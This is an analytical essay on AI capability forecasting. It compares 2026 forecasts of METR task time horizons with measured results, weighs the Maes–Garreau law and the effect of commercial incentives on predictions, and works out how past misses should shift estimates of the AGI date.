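On 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at 80 percent reliability was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the record would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

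The experts seem to have gone wrong by assuming that the earlier pace would continue. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, as they forecast, takes 1.18 doublings, or one every 7.1 months over the 8.4 months left in the year. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found almost exactly that pace for the previous six years. But Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the recent doubling time at only about 135 days. With a doubling every four months, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours.

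The figure is now probably far above all of these, though nobody can say exactly how far. In August, Mythos Preview was still the newest entry in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Measurements that long are 50 percent horizons, which are always longer than 80 percent horizons. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements with much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the exponential trend continues on tasks with checkable answers. Naam gives the most specific estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for the best model on 1 September.

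The reconstructed time horizon of 26.7 hours is nearly eight times the experts' median. If it is right, AI passed the eight-hour mark within months of the survey, while the median expert expected that to happen in 2030. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If 26.7 hours is too high by that factor, the horizon is still more than eleven hours.

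People close to the measurements also guessed too low. In January, Cotra predicted that the 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by December, with a range of 15 to 40. She withdrew that prediction in March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could measure it. METR was running out of long tasks, and its figures for how long those tasks take people were unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). By June, METR (2026) could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks.

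Some forecasts of the same measure were too early. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Another LessWrong user replied that the fastest curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. The record was still below four hours in May 2026, so the curve was at least four months too early. Greenblatt had thought a 50 percent horizon of eight hours was plausible by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

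Some past doublings of the time horizon also took little improvement in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

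The reduction is larger for real work outside the test suite. Naam compares his reconstructed 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The central estimates for real work are roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so his figure is 133 and 177 times as long. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

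Part of that gap may come from tasks that were impossible as set, an objection Naam addresses. If 15 percent of the tasks in a sample are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, so its horizon will look very short. But this probably doesn't explain the full factor of 33. The panel's forecasts for the benchmark were too cautious, but treating the benchmark as a measure of ordinary work would overstate how well AI can do that work.

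### Dates within a lifetime

A popular explanation for early dates is that people hope to see the event themselves. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds to computers. She found that the predicted dates matched the years the colleagues would turn seventy surprisingly well. The writer Kevin Kelly turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people tend to place a hopeful prediction at the latest date that still falls within their lives.

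The evidence for the law was a handful of anecdotes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked it in 2012 against 95 dated predictions, drawn from a collection of 257 statements about AI. The predicted dates fell well before and well after the forecasters' likely deaths, with no cluster around that time. However, more than a third of the predictions put AI about 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to attract attention but too far off for anyone to check soon.

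The famous cases don't fit the law very well either. Simon turned 69 in his deadline year, which is a good match, but Minsky turned only 51 in 1978, and Kurzweil will have to live to 97 to see 2045. The researchers who gave a date of 2116 for the full automation of labor can't have expected to live that long. The law also can't explain a forecast of 2027 by people who should have decades left to live.

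### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

The heads of AI companies see new systems months before the public does, and they gain when investors expect rapid progress. Academics usually have less money at stake, but they often judge by models that the companies have already replaced. Financial interests and limited access to the newest systems can both distort forecasts, and the accuracy of earlier predictions gives some idea of how much.

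Inside knowledge helps more with describing the present than with predicting the future. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027 largely because METR had seen data from inside Anthropic that Lifland's group had not. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car program and could ride in its unreleased cars whenever he liked, said his team was committed to making sure that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driver's license at sixteen. By 2020, driverless rides were available only in parts of Phoenix.

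Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Fifteen months later, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, where one would expect the share to be among the highest. Amodei's prediction was too early by months rather than decades. It concerned his own industry and a tool his company made, whereas Urmson's forecast also depended on roads, regulators and bad weather.

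Commercial interest doesn't always favor exaggeration. A company that misleads investors in its listing papers can be sued, which is a reason to take what Anthropic's papers say about its acceleration threshold, cited by Cotra, more seriously than a remark on a podcast. But in a list of risks, warning too much is also safer than warning too little. The best evidence from a company is the kind that makes its product look worse, such as OpenAI's report that its models do less well on employees' real tasks than on METR's tests. That report deserves more weight than Altman's remarks about the singularity.

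Grace and colleagues caution that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the economic or political conditions that affect when a technology arrives. Superforecasters have shown general skill at prediction, but their forecasts about the Olympiad were less accurate than those of the AI experts. It seems reasonable to rely most on insiders for what their systems can do today, but to give little weight to anyone's predicted date for something that has to happen outside a laboratory.

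### How much the misses count

Most of the long run of failed dates for human-level AI would exist whenever it arrived. The forecasts for 1985, 2000 and 2010 were wrong whether it comes in 2030 or 2130, so their failure isn't evidence for one of those dates over the other. The failures can show which forecasting methods don't work.

Expert confidence has been an unreliable basis for predictions, since Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive. Extrapolating from hardware growth has also been unreliable, at least without some account of what the hardware will do. Musk gives no method for his dates, so the old failures count heavily against them. Those failures count less against forecasts based on the measured performance of working systems, because there was nothing comparable to measure in 1965. Recent errors from that approach, some too early and some too late, have mostly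 been months or a few years.

Before Simon and Newell made their chess prediction, they had written a program that proved theorems in logic, and they mistakenly took its success at a well-defined task as a sign that AI would soon succeed at the rest. AI now proves far harder theorems, and people could be making the same mistake again.

The late forecasts do justify moving other dates earlier. The expert panel's median year for AGI was 2050, 24 years after the survey. On the time horizon, the experts in effect assumed a doubling every seven months, when the recent pace was about every four. Shortening the 24 years in the same proportion gives roughly 14 years, or 2040. In the Olympiad tournament, the experts expected to wait eight years and waited three, and applying that ratio gives roughly 2035. Both dates are much earlier than 2050 but still well after 2027.

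Even this correction may be too large, because it is based on the cases where forecasters were most wrong. Those cases all involve answers that a program or a grader can check, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on checkable tasks but was unlikely to fully automate AI research. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

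Models are improving even at tasks that need judgment. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If models also start to do tasks that need judgment years ahead of forecasts, a date of 2050 will be much harder to defend.
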